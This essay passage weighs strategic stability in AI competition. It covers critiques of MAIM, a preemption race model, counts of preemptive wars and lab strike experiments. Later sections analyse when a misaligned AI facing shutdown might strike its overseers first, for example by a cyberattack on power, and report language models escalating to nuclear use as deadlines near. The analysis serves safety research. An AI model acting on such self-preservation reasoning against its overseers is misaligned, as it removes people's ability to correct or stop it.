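Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examined MAIM for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. One of their objections, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, is that a state loses its programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked, so it might as well carry on and hope to keep the programme.

Suppose a finished project would be worth 100 to a state, the attempt costs 10, and rivals have an 80% chance of stopping it. The state still gains 10 on average by trying. To deter it, rivals would need more than a 90% chance of success, or would have to threaten something besides the project. Nuclear retaliation doesn't have this weakness, because it leaves an attacker far worse off than doing nothing would have.

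Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to go ahead. The state would have to divert money from research to protection. If rivals threatened only the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, it might choose safer ones. And if it refused all inspections and fortified its data centres, others would know what it intended. These are real benefits, but they fall short of deterrence. Safer methods would also do more to reduce the fear of losing control of AI than the fear of a rival's weapon.

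Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that sabotage could do more than delay AI development, because algorithms and chips will keep improving and developers may eventually not need enormous data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept this. They hope to postpone superintelligence for some years, until states can agree on limits and verify them.

Methods of sabotage may also become more dangerous over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect important projects to improve their security, perhaps by using thousands of AIs to find and fix software flaws. If hacking and spying stopped working, a state could disable its rival's project only with missiles.

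Even a short delay can change who is ahead. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an essay by Wildeford and Delaney, criticised MAIM soon after its publication. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the two noted that the United States and China are probably only months apart. If the leader is three months ahead and sabotage delays it by six, the attacker is now three months ahead, and the victim has the same reason to attack. To show that it wanted safety rather than the lead, the attacker would have to hold back its own work too. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to attack would probably agree to that.

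### Deploying first and attacking first

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) uses "preemption" in the economic sense. In economics, a preemption game is a race in which each player wants to act before the other, for example by launching a product first. In Tan's model, two countries race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any cognitive task a person can, but neither attacks the other.

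Let π be the chance that the AGI turns out to be safe, V its value to the winner, I the cost of deploying it, and D the loss each country suffers if it is unsafe. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

The disaster would hit both countries whoever caused it, so it appears in both lines and cancels out. A country therefore does better by deploying first whenever V is greater than I/π. With invented values of π = 0.5, I = 10 and D = 1,000, it deploys if V is above 20, but deploying is better than neither country deploying only if V is above 1,020. Tan calls the gap between these thresholds the "suicide region". If D rises to 10,000, the upper threshold rises to 10,020 but the lower one stays at 20, so a worse disaster does not slow the race.

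Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where second-strike capability makes it safe to wait, so the prospect of a worse war deters more strongly. In his AGI race, the loser has no second strike, and either the winner dominates it or both suffer the disaster.

Concern about safety can even speed up the race. If a country thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%, it will expect deploying first to reduce the chance of disaster by ten percentage points. If D is 1,000, that reduction is worth 100, far more than the cost of deployment.

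The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the first country waits. If the rival might not deploy, and both countries get zero when nobody does, the disaster no longer cancels out completely.

| Chance that the rival deploys if we wait | Deploying first is better if V is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20 |
| 90% | 120 |
| 50% | 520 |
| 0% | 1,020 |

Even a 10% chance that the rival will hold back makes the threshold six times as high. Tan acknowledges that in a RAND model by Lisa Abraham and colleagues, where countries decide whether to race at all, both holding back is a stable outcome if the feared disaster is bad enough. Tan's model fits countries that have given up on stopping each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that neither the United States nor China is certain to race, and that if either does, the other becomes more likely to.

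The model also leaves out sabotage. If V is 100, deploying first is worth −460 and letting the rival deploy is worth −500. A country would then accept a loss of up to 460 to carry out an attack that was certain to stop the rival, as long as the country also held back from deploying. So the pressure that makes countries deploy too early also gives them a reason to attack.

Tan's remedies include sharing the benefits of AGI. If the loser were sure to get 40% of them, the lower threshold would rise from 20 to 100, and with equal shares neither country would gain by going first. But a winner able to dominate everyone could refuse to share. He also warns that inspections calm a race only while both countries are far from AGI. A country that sees it is about to lose may rush out an unsafe system or attack its rival.

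### Would a nuclear-armed target back down?

Delaney breaks the prediction that MAIM will restrain the United States into three steps and roughly estimates the odds of each. He puts a 70% chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If they would, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates give the prediction about a 25% chance of being right. They also imply a 17% chance that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down, which is high for a confrontation between nuclear powers.

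He thinks the United States might back down because its public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and because China would probably offer to limit its own AI. But American leaders might not want to look weak, and they might think China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" that had no consequences.

A missile strike on a data centre would be especially dangerous. Delaney notes that China apparently has no way to show that long-range missiles fired at the United States aren't nuclear.

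Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM "doesn't depend on retaliation", because states would sabotage a project when they saw it as a threat, whether or not anyone had attacked them. This answers critics who objected that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation of nuclear deterrence, but it doesn't tell us whether the sabotaged state would retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that an unmanaged race would be more likely to escalate than one with agreed steps and inspections. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum considered the same comparison and could not say whether racing or deterrence carries the greater risk of nuclear war.

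Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the United States or China would start a preventive war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a government might do so again if its rival's AIs were clearly improving themselves rapidly. Such rapid improvement would be the large, sudden shift in power that bargaining theory identifies as a cause of war.

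War could also start less directly, from a crisis that both sides expect to win. AI is so hard to measure that both might make this mistake, and one might not know that hackers had already compromised its forces. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is the most likely place for such a crisis. Delaney adds that if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, an attack on data centres in the United States would seem much less extraordinary.

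Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they say most talk of a race comes from Americans, including technology companies that benefit from it. If they are right, the United States could provoke the competition it fears, or attack a project that was not aimed at domination.

Some RAND researchers want to make attacks on AI projects less useful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes strengthening the American AI industry so that it could survive an attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. Protecting the industry in this way is close to what Wohlstetter wanted for American bombers, and it conflicts with the MAIM proposal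 to leave data centres exposed. A government whose AI industry could survive sabotage would have less reason to panic in a crisis. But the same protection would help a state that was trying to dominate the others, so other states would need some way to check what it was building.

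## How rare are preemptive wars, and what does that imply for AI?

There have been very few preemptive wars. There should have been many if a side that fears an attack usually tries to attack first, as arguments about first strikes usually assume, whether between states or between people and AIs. Preventive wars are more common, but how much more depends on the definition.

### Reiter's three preemptive wars

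The best-known count of preemptive wars is *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) by the political scientist Dan Reiter. He examined why the attacker attacked in each of the 67 wars between states that a standard dataset lists from 1816 to 1980. He counted a war as preemptive only if the main reason was fear of an enemy attack in the near future, which excluded wars of conquest and preventive wars. Only three qualified: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967.

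Reiter's explanation was largely political. A government that attacks first can lose support at home and help from allies because it looks like the aggressor. Governments may also doubt that surprise will gain them much. Richard Betts adds in *Striking First: A History of Thankfully Lost Opportunities* (2003) that governments can rarely tell whether an opponent is preparing to attack or only taking precautions.

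Even these three wars are not clear examples of preemption. In 1914 the great powers' war plans relied on mobilising fast and attacking at once, so when one of them mobilised, the others felt they had to follow. Germany declared war on Russia a day after learning that the Russian army was mobilising. But Germany also had its preventive motive, and it is hard to say whether prevention or preemption mattered more.

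China entered the Korean War in the autumn of 1950, as American-led forces advanced through North Korea towards the Yalu River on the Chinese border. Chinese leaders feared that the Americans would cross the river, though Betts thinks they would almost certainly have stopped there. China would have had a reason to fight even if its leaders had felt safe, because it also had to save its ally, North Korea.

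Of the three, Betts considers only Israel's 1967 attack clearly justified. Egypt had closed the Strait of Tiran to Israeli shipping, and Arab leaders were talking openly of war. Israel also couldn't wait long, because it had to call up its reservists to match the Arab armies and couldn't keep them away from their jobs for long without ruining the economy. On 5 June its air force destroyed most of Egypt's on the ground.

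It is still unclear whether Egypt was about to attack Israel in 1967. Menachem Begin, a minister in the Israeli government at the time, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in Sinai did not prove that it was. Israel also waited about two weeks while its envoys tried to find out how the United States would react. So even in the standard example of preemption, concern about the political consequences delayed the attack.

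Two of the three attackers joined a conflict that had already begun. Austria-Hungary had declared war on Serbia before Germany attacked, and North Korea had invaded the South four months before Chinese troops entered the war. Fear of an imminent attack therefore turned a crisis into a war in only one of Reiter's cases, 1967, and made an existing war much larger in the other two.

### Why Lindley's count is so much higher

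Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, estimated that 29% of the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997 were preemptive or preventive. He inferred each attacker's motives from databases that record who started each war and which states were "revisionist", meaning they wanted to overturn the status quo. He reasoned that a state content with the status quo would start a war only if it felt threatened.

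| Who attacked whom | Wars | Preemptive or preventive? |
|---|---|---|
| Content state attacked a revisionist | 15 | Yes |
| Content state attacked another content state | 2 | Probably |
| Revisionist attacked another revisionist | 9 | Possibly |
| Revisionist attacked a content state | 53 | No |

The first row gives a minimum of 19%, and the first three together give a maximum of 33%. To choose a figure between them, Lindley compared the two sides' strength, using an index of population, industry and military spending. In the 15 clear cases, the attacker had on average 45% of the combined power. Revisionists that attacked content states had 70%, presumably because they could choose a good moment. Adding the 11 doubtful wars to the clear cases raised the average only to 48%, about what one would expect if three of the 11 were wars of choice and eight were anticipatory. That would make 23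 of the 79 wars anticipatory, or 29%.

This estimate is very rough. It assumes that weak attackers probably acted out of fear, and it applies an average from 15 wars to 11 others. Some of the 15 clear cases are also doubtful. One is Italy's 1911 attack on the Ottoman Empire, which is included because the database lists the Ottomans as the revisionists, even though Italy set out to seize Libya. Another is the Vietnam War, which Lindley considers an anomaly. He refused to correct such cases by hand, because readers might suspect him of choosing the corrections that suited him and because errors in the other direction might cancel them out. These are fair reasons to leave the data alone, but nobody has shown that the errors cancel out.

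The two counts hardly overlap. Lindley's method excludes the First World War, because Austria-Hungary was both the first attacker and a revisionist, and it places the Korean War among the doubtful cases based on North Korea's invasion, not China's entry. Even the 1967 war counts as preemptive only under one definition of starting a war. In one database, the initiator is the side that first attacked in strength, which was Israel. In another, it is the side that first threatened, displayed or used force, which was Syria in 1967 and Poland in the Second World War.

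Most of the gap between 4% and 29% comes from what Reiter and Lindley counted. Reiter counted wars caused by fear of an imminent attack, while Lindley combined those with preventive wars because his data don't include timing. The political scientist Jack Levy finds prevention much more common than preemption. Betts agrees, but only if one accepts the attackers' own reasons, since most governments that attack without an immediate provocation believe they are heading off a later danger. A count based on those beliefs would include many wars that the victims saw as plain aggression.

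Both figures are shares of wars, so they leave out every crisis that ended peacefully and don't measure the chance that a frightened government will attack. One of Lindley's databases lists about 2,300 disputes in which a state threatened, displayed or used force. His 23 wars are equal to about 1% of that number, and Reiter's three to little more than 0.1%. But most of these disputes were minor, and in many neither side had any reason to expect an attack. So the rate among crises with serious fear on both sides must be higher than 0.1%, though nobody has a good list of such crises.

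### Governments that decided to wait

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons until the first Soviet test in 1949, and a large lead for years afterwards. Betts names the navy secretary Francis Matthews, Senator John McClellan and General Orvil Anderson among the prominent Americans who promoted an attack on the Soviet Union in the early 1950s. The Truman administration disowned Matthews's remarks, and the Air Force suspended Anderson.

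Historians differ on how close preventive war came to being policy. The Office of Net Assessment report holds that it was never seriously considered, probably because Americans had a strong moral aversion to starting wars. According to Betts, officials not far below the top of the government did seriously consider it. In a 1953 letter to Dulles, Eisenhower wondered whether the United States might have a duty to start a war at the best moment, which supports Betts's account.

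Moral aversion was probably not the only restraint. NSC-68, the main American strategy paper of 1950, argued against a surprise attack because many Americans would find it repugnant, but also because atomic bombing alone would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender. The Red Army could still have overrun Western Europe. It is hard to know whether either the moral or the military objection would have been enough alone to prevent an attack.

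The debate over China was more specific, because the targets were a few nuclear sites in a country that could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out Nikita Khrushchev about stopping the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study then argued that a small Chinese arsenal wouldn't shift the balance of power enough to justify an attack. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, though they did not rule out acting with the Soviet Union or during a wider war. China tested its first bomb the following month.

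Betts thinks both decisions look wise in hindsight. Stalin died in 1953, and within a decade of the debate about China, President Nixon had turned Mao from an enemy into a tacit ally against Moscow. A government that attacks to prevent a future war loses the chance that the danger will fade by itself.

But the Cold War happened only once, and if the Cuban Missile Crisis had ended in nuclear war, historians would probably judge the advocates of preventive war less harshly. Betts's own best example in favor of preventive war is France's failure to stop Hitler from sending troops into the Rhineland in 1936, when Germany was still weak. But he doubts that a French attack would have solved the underlying problem of German power, and he points out that nobody at the time could have known what would follow.

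North Korea is another case in which waiting had a downside. According to Military Strategy Magazine, the US defence secretary William Perry urged President Clinton in 1994 to bomb the nuclear facilities at Yongbyon. He warned that within two or three years North Korea would be making a dozen bombs a year. The United States and North Korea instead signed an agreement that froze plutonium production there, so Perry's forecast did not come true. But the agreement later collapsed, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

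On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israeli leaders knew that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. The chief of staff wanted to bomb first, but Prime Minister Golda Meir refused because Israel might need American help and would be less likely to get it if it had started the war. Israel suffered heavy losses in the first days, and the United States then airlifted weapons to it. Israeli leaders had almost no doubt about the enemy's plans, so doubt can't explain their decision. This case is the best evidence that the political harm from striking first can outweigh a real first-strike advantage.

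### Attacks on nuclear facilities

Governments have been more willing to bomb a rival's nuclear sites than to start a full preventive war. Most lists of wars omit such raids because few people die in them. Lindley's list, for example, includes only wars with more than a thousand battle deaths. But shutting down a suspected AI is more like one of these raids than like a war, because the attacker wants to remove a capability before it is ready and would like the conflict to end there.

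In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Betts thinks the attack may have spurred Iraq's nuclear programme instead of delaying it, though many people regard it as a success because Iraq did not get a bomb. A reactor alone does not make a weapon, and it is not clear that Iraq was close to having the plants it would have needed to extract plutonium or enrich uranium. Within ten years of the attack, Iraq could enrich uranium anyway.

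The Israeli attack on a Syrian reactor in September 2007 seems to have been more successful. North Korea had helped build the reactor in secret in Syria's eastern desert. Israel had asked the United States to bomb it, but President George W. Bush declined, partly because American intelligence agencies had found no plant for turning its fuel into weapons. After the raid, Syria cleared the site, did not retaliate and apparently never rebuilt the reactor. Israel made retaliation less likely by not admitting to the raid until 2018, which let the Syrian government avoid public humiliation.

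Iran was a much harder target because it had several nuclear sites, some deep underground, and thousands of trained staff. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, commanders and scientists on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June by attacking Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities and at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire on 24 June. Israel called the attack preemptive, but it was preventive by the definitions used here, because American intelligence agencies had not concluded that Iran had decided to build a bomb.

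An early American military assessment estimated the delay at a few months, but the Pentagon later said it was up to two years. Before the attack, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. At the end of 2025, international inspectors still couldn't verify where it was. The bombing destroyed equipment, but it also left the attackers with much less information about what remained.

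Reiter (2006), in *Preventive War and Its Alternatives*, found that preventive attacks had generally failed to delay the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He judged that deterrence had been very good at preventing states from using such weapons, and diplomacy moderately good at limiting their spread. His study predates the attacks on Syria and Iran. Syria is a partial exception to his finding, perhaps because, unlike Iran, it depended on one reactor and on foreign help, so it could not easily start again.

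Overseers who want to stop an AI that runs in one data centre are in a position like Israel's over Syria. If the AI may have copied itself elsewhere, their position is more like the one over Iran, where an attack can leave the attacker knowing less than before.

### Choosing a comparison for AI

This record applies to AI only if war is a good comparison, and for overseers it probably isn't. Governments rarely strike first because war is expensive, bloody and hard to stop. Pausing a model is cheap and reversible, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic did it several times between them, once when no incident had occurred. The rarity of preemptive war is no reason to expect overseers to hesitate over a short pause. It is relevant when stopping the AI would be destructive, such as when overseers would have to shut down much of the internet.

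Preemptive war, which is very rare, is the closest match for an AI that fears being shut down tonight. An AI that expects to be replaced next year is more like a state considering preventive war, which has been more common. Neither comparison is very close, because a government that decides not to attack usually survives. An army officer who learns that the president is about to purge him may be a better model, since he, like the AI, could lose everything by waiting. The frequency of wars between states can't be used to estimate how often such officers attempt a coup.

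Preemptive wars may have been rare because attacking first seldom gained much. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* argues that the advantages of striking first rarely outweigh the losses from fighting, as they must in Fearon's account to cause a war by themselves. The record before 1945 fits this explanation well. Reiter found only one preemptive war in that period, even though nobody had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Armies took weeks to move and months to defeat, so a surprise attack could rarely disarm a country.

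Preemptive wars remained rare after 1945, even though a surprise attack could do far more damage than before. This was partly because governments took Wohlstetter's and Schelling's warnings seriously and spent a great deal of money to reduce the danger. They put missiles on submarines, built warning systems and negotiated over surprise attacks. The rarity of preemptive wars therefore doesn't show that AI developers can do without similar precautions.

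### Would the same restraints hold back an AI?

Reiter's political costs would do little to deter an AI directly, because it has no voters or legislature to persuade and doesn't need to explain its attack in public. If Americans' moral aversion to starting wars was as important in the early Cold War as the Office of Net Assessment report suggests, an AI with a similar aversion would be much safer, but a misaligned AI may not have one. Overseers do face political costs, which depend on what they shut down. A company might pause an unreleased model without anyone outside noticing, but switching off one that hospitals use would bring complaints within minutes.

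Alliances might restrain an AI more than one would expect. Golda Meir held back from striking first in 1973 because Israel depended on American weapons. An AI that still needs people to keep it running would have more reason to hold back than Israel did, because it would be attacking the people it relied on. This restraint would weaken if the AI could get help from people who didn't know what they were helping with.

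A government with a reputation for aggression may suffer for it for decades. An AI that expects to be deleted next week does not expect to be around for such consequences. Its attack could make people harsher towards later AIs, but it would care about that only if those AIs shared its goals. Overseers, however, will be dealing with other models long afterwards. If they shut down a peaceful AI after promising to spare it, later models could learn of this from their training data and have less reason to trust a similar promise. Reputation should therefore restrain overseers more than the AI in front of them, provided they expect AIs to notice how they behave.

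The historical record gives both sides good reason to doubt that they would succeed. Lindley found that attackers in his 15 clear cases won only 47% of their wars, while revisionist states that attacked content ones won between 57% and 66%, depending on the database. He also reports that countries that started wars won 73% of them in the nineteenth century but only 33% after 1945. In *Backfire*, Helfstein (2011) compared centrally planned surprise attacks from 1950 to 1990 and found that they usually caught the victim unprepared but rarely achieved the attacker's larger aims. The victims still fought back, and the wars were no less deadly. An AI's cyberattack on power and communications could likewise succeed at first but fail to stop people from shutting the AI down.

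However, doubt about winning restrains only a side that has something to lose by attacking. A 47% chance of victory is a poor gamble for a government that could have stayed at peace, but it could be a good one for an AI that expects to be shut down whatever it does, as in the earlier extension of Saklakov's model. Overseers can therefore weaken this restraint, the one that carries over best from states to AIs, by making shutdown seem certain.

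### What a low base rate can tell us

RAND's *Striking First* reduces the decision to attack to two variables, the certainty of the threat and the first-strike advantage. Most crises score low on at least one, so the average rate of preemption across all crises is a poor guide to a crisis that scores high on both.

Suppose that in 990 out of 1,000 crises the advantage of striking first is small and the chance of an attack is 0.1%. In the other ten the advantage is very large and the chance is 50%. There will be about six attacks in all, a rate of 0.6%. Applying that rate to one of the ten dangerous crises would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 80.

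A record with no attacks is weak evidence that attacks are unlikely when it covers only a few relevant cases. The United States may have been able to disarm an opponent in a handful of Cold War crises, but it never tried. If there were ten such crises, each with a 26% chance of an attack, all ten would end without one about one time in 20. There are no comparable cases for an AI that leads in one domain and faces shutdown.

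For this reason, Reiter's count of only three preemptive wars offers limited reassurance about AI. If an AI could disable its overseers by acting first and was certain to lose everything by waiting, the hundreds of border disputes that ended peacefully would be almost irrelevant to what it did next.

The record is much more useful against the claim that fear alone is enough to make a government attack first. Since 1816 there have surely been at least 20 crises in which one side had serious reason to expect an attack. If there were exactly 20, and such fear gave a government a 50% chance of attacking first, the chance of three or fewer preemptive attacks would be about 0.1%. A 10% chance per crisis would fit Reiter's count of three well, and the more such crises there were, the lower the best estimate would be.

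During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, American bombers were on high alert, and both the American and Soviet governments had reason to think that war might start within days. In 1973 Israel knew the date of the attack. None of the three governments struck first, and in both cases the leaders could name something they would lose by doing so. Someone who predicts that an AI will attack its overseers out of fear therefore also has to show that the AI would expect to gain a great deal by striking first and would have little to lose if it turned out to be wrong.

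## What do experiments show about striking first under threat?

Historians can rarely tell how much fear alone contributed to an attack, because a frightened government usually also has territory, allies or prestige at stake. In a laboratory, researchers can remove these other motives and change one condition at a time, such as whether the opponent can attack at all.

### A button that disarms a stranger

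In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) paired people who knew nothing about each other and gave each 1,500 yen. For 60 seconds, either player could press a button that cost the attacker 100 yen and the other player 1,000 yen, and disabled the other player's button. If neither pressed, both kept all their money. Nobody could get richer by attacking.

*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), a later study that used the same game, reports that almost half of the players pressed the button. When only one player in each pair had a working button, 1 of those 26 players pressed it. All 26 had the same chance to hurt a stranger and finish ahead, so spite explains very little of the first result. The difference came from knowing that the other player could strike too.

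The strike rate suggests that players had reason to expect an attack, although Simunovic argues otherwise in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, a thesis on these experiments. A player who attacks someone who would have waited loses 100 yen. If both try to attack, each has a roughly even chance of being first and expects 950 yen, while a player who waits and is hit keeps only 500. By Schelling's rule, attacking is the better choice once the chance of being attacked exceeds about 18%. Since almost half of the players attacked, those who struck out of fear did better on average than those who waited.

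Two later studies used different stakes. *Intergroup Biases* halved the damage and tested 176 Japanese students. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) tested 399 students, some playing alone and others in groups of three. The thresholds in the table follow from the payoffs, and the strike rates are for one-on-one games.

| Study | Starting money | Victim's loss | Attacking pays if the chance of attack is above | Players who attacked |
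|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues | 1,500 yen | 1,000 yen | 18% | Almost half |
| *Intergroup Biases* | 1,000 yen | 500 yen | 33% | 19% |
| Mifune and colleagues | 500 yen | 400 yen | 40% | About 40% |

The first two rows fit the theory, since fewer people attacked when they had less to fear, but the third row doesn't, because attacks were common even though the threshold was highest. Mifune's players had first rehearsed winning and losing, which may have made an attack seem more likely. They also had five minutes to think before the game began, so panic is not a good explanation.

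In *Intergroup Biases*, the researchers divided the students by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. They attacked members of their own group exactly as often as members of the other group. Men were more likely to attack than women, at 30% compared with about 5%.

In an experiment by Mifune and colleagues, groups of three facing one person attacked about twice as often as players in the other conditions. The researchers had expected people to attack more often when they faced a group. A group stood to lose 1,200 yen in total and its opponent only 400, which may have made the group more nervous. Or the groups may have assumed that a lone opponent would be frightened enough to attack first. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

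### Arsenals, secrecy and trade

A single round gives players no chance to build trust. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) had pairs earn money over many rounds. In any round, one player could "deactivate" the other, who then lost everything earned so far and most of what he could earn later, and could no longer strike back. The researchers found no pure nastiness, but players strongly feared it in each other. Hostility was much lower where players trusted each other. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) reports that fear led up to 80% of players to strike in some conditions.

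The 2019 experiment added weapons. In each of 12 rounds, 228 Australian students earned a few dollars and could spend $1 on a "rocket". A strike cost $1.50 and worked only if the attacker had more rockets. If both sides had the same number, it disabled both, and if the attacker had fewer, it disabled only the attacker. A thirteenth round allowed one last strike.

| Condition | Pairs | Pairs in which someone struck |
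|---|---|---|
| Each player sees the other's rockets | 29 | 45% |
| Rockets are hidden | 29 | 10% |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 70% |
| One player starts ahead, but the two can trade | 26 | 27% |

When players could see each other's rockets, nobody struck an equally armed opponent. In 12 of the 29 pairs, both players bought a rocket every round and kept the peace at great expense. In the other 17, one player got ahead at some point, and 13 of those pairs ended in a strike, usually immediately.

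Hiding the rockets prevented most attacks. In 16 of the hidden pairs, one player was ahead at some point but didn't know it, and none of those pairs fought. This supports Fearon's view that an attacker's doubts are a strong restraint. Secrecy did not reduce spending on rockets, though. It prevented attacks because a failed strike ruined the attacker.

Nine of the 30 players who started ahead struck in the first round. Of the 21 who waited, four were later overtaken and disabled by their opponents, so a fear of this would have been justified. Most strikes came when the lead was only half a rocket, while seven of the nine peaceful pairs had a gap of at least one and a half. A player has a reason to hurry when the opponent can overturn a narrow lead in the next round. But part of this pattern is automatic, because a player who strikes in the first round has no time to build a larger lead.

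To test trade, the researchers let pairs bargain over $7 each round for as long as neither player had struck. Players who agreed on a split received their shares instead of that round's usual earnings, which always totaled less than $7 for the pair. The share of pairs with a strike fell from 70% to 27%. This shows that trade can calm fear, which is encouraging for Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs a stake in trade with people. But the attacker in this game could not take the victim's money, so the experiment doesn't show that trade would restrain an AI that wanted the resources people control.

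Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, tested the other motive for striking early. A rising player makes an offer to a declining player, who can accept it or fight. If the declining player accepts, the two bargain again after the odds have shifted against him. The rising player cannot start a war, which rules out fear of attack. Each stage is worth 1, so war is inevitable in theory if:

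2 × (declining player's first-stage chance of winning) − (cost of fighting) > 1

The left side is what the declining player expects from fighting for both prizes at once. The right side is the most the rising player can offer in the first stage. Any promise about the second stage is worthless.

Players fought less often when the shift in power was smaller or when the rising player could make a binding promise, as Fearon and Powell would predict. But the differences were much smaller than in the theory, which predicts certain war in some conditions and certain peace in others. Players also fought less when they could send each other messages or were paired repeatedly. When fighting was very expensive and the rising player made a generous first offer, preventive war almost disappeared. In an earlier experiment, Tingley (2011) found more preventive wars when players gave more weight to the future,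 which fits the argument that a patient AI has more to gain by striking before a shutdown.

These studies show that fear can make people attack even when they have nothing to gain. They are poor guides to how often fear would lead to attacks elsewhere, because the players were mostly students and had only a few dollars at stake. Attacking also took just one click, and it always worked if the player was fast enough or had more rockets.

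### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Before each move, each model predicted its opponent's move and announced what it intended to do, but it didn't have to follow through.

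At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it. Payne writes in the main text that in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which a random accident built into the game turned into all-out war. But in some footnotes he describes GPT-5.2 as choosing all-out war, so it is less certain that the model stopped short of it. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing.

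Nine games had no deadline except a distant 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Most ended early because one side won outright. Otherwise, the side holding more territory at the deadline won. On Payne's scale, which the models could not see, 100 is all-out conventional war, 450 is the first use of a nuclear weapon and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war.

| Model | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline |
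|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The deadline greatly changed GPT-5.2's behaviour but had almost no effect on the other two models' average behaviour. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. In one game over mineral deposits, it was behind on the final turn, reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover", and made a limited nuclear strike and won.

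GPT-5.2's opponents did not expect it to escalate as time ran out. In another game, Claude was close to total victory with one turn left after the current one, and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weak resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won. An overseer could make the same mistake by judging a model only on how it behaves when it has plenty of time.

GPT-5.2's behaviour resembles how an AI close to shutdown might respond to a use-it-or-lose-it incentive. But Payne's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deadlines, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, the models read that defeat would destroy their government and that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline from the rest of the scenario, and that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all his findings.

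### How much did the prompt decide?

The First Strike Crisis is the scenario closest to Schelling's problem. In it, a model is told that its opponent may launch a massive nuclear attack within hours, and that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation". It is also told that the side that strikes first will probably survive and dominate, and that failing to act means certain destruction.

If a model accepts all this, striking first is the right answer. Schelling's householder has to decide how likely the burglar is to shoot, but here the prompt already establishes both that likelihood and the value of shooting first. A model that attacks may be following the story it was given, so its attack is weak evidence that it would reach the same conclusion from ambiguous facts.

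However, models responded to the prompt differently from game to game. Against GPT-5.2, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn, reasoning that its chance to preempt was disappearing. Against Gemini, Claude opened by returning its forces to their starting positions. Another part of its briefing described the intelligence as only moderately reliable, and Claude reasoned that acting on bad information could cause the attack it was trying to prevent. Gemini then became less aggressive too, and Claude later escalated and won. Payne also reports that GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds of this scenario when no deadline was enforced, which is better evidence for a deadline effect than the main comparison. But his list of nine open-ended games doesn't include those rounds, so it is hard to know how much weight to give them.

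The game's scoring matters at least as much as its story. In each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Using nuclear weapons weakened both sides' forces, but a model could still win afterward, and it didn't have to face voters or govern a ruined country. Payne found that opponents backed down after only 4 of 28 turns in which a model used nuclear weapons, and he concludes that the nuclear taboo is weak in these models. A simpler explanation is that backing down usually lost territory and the rules made nuclear war less bad than it would really be.

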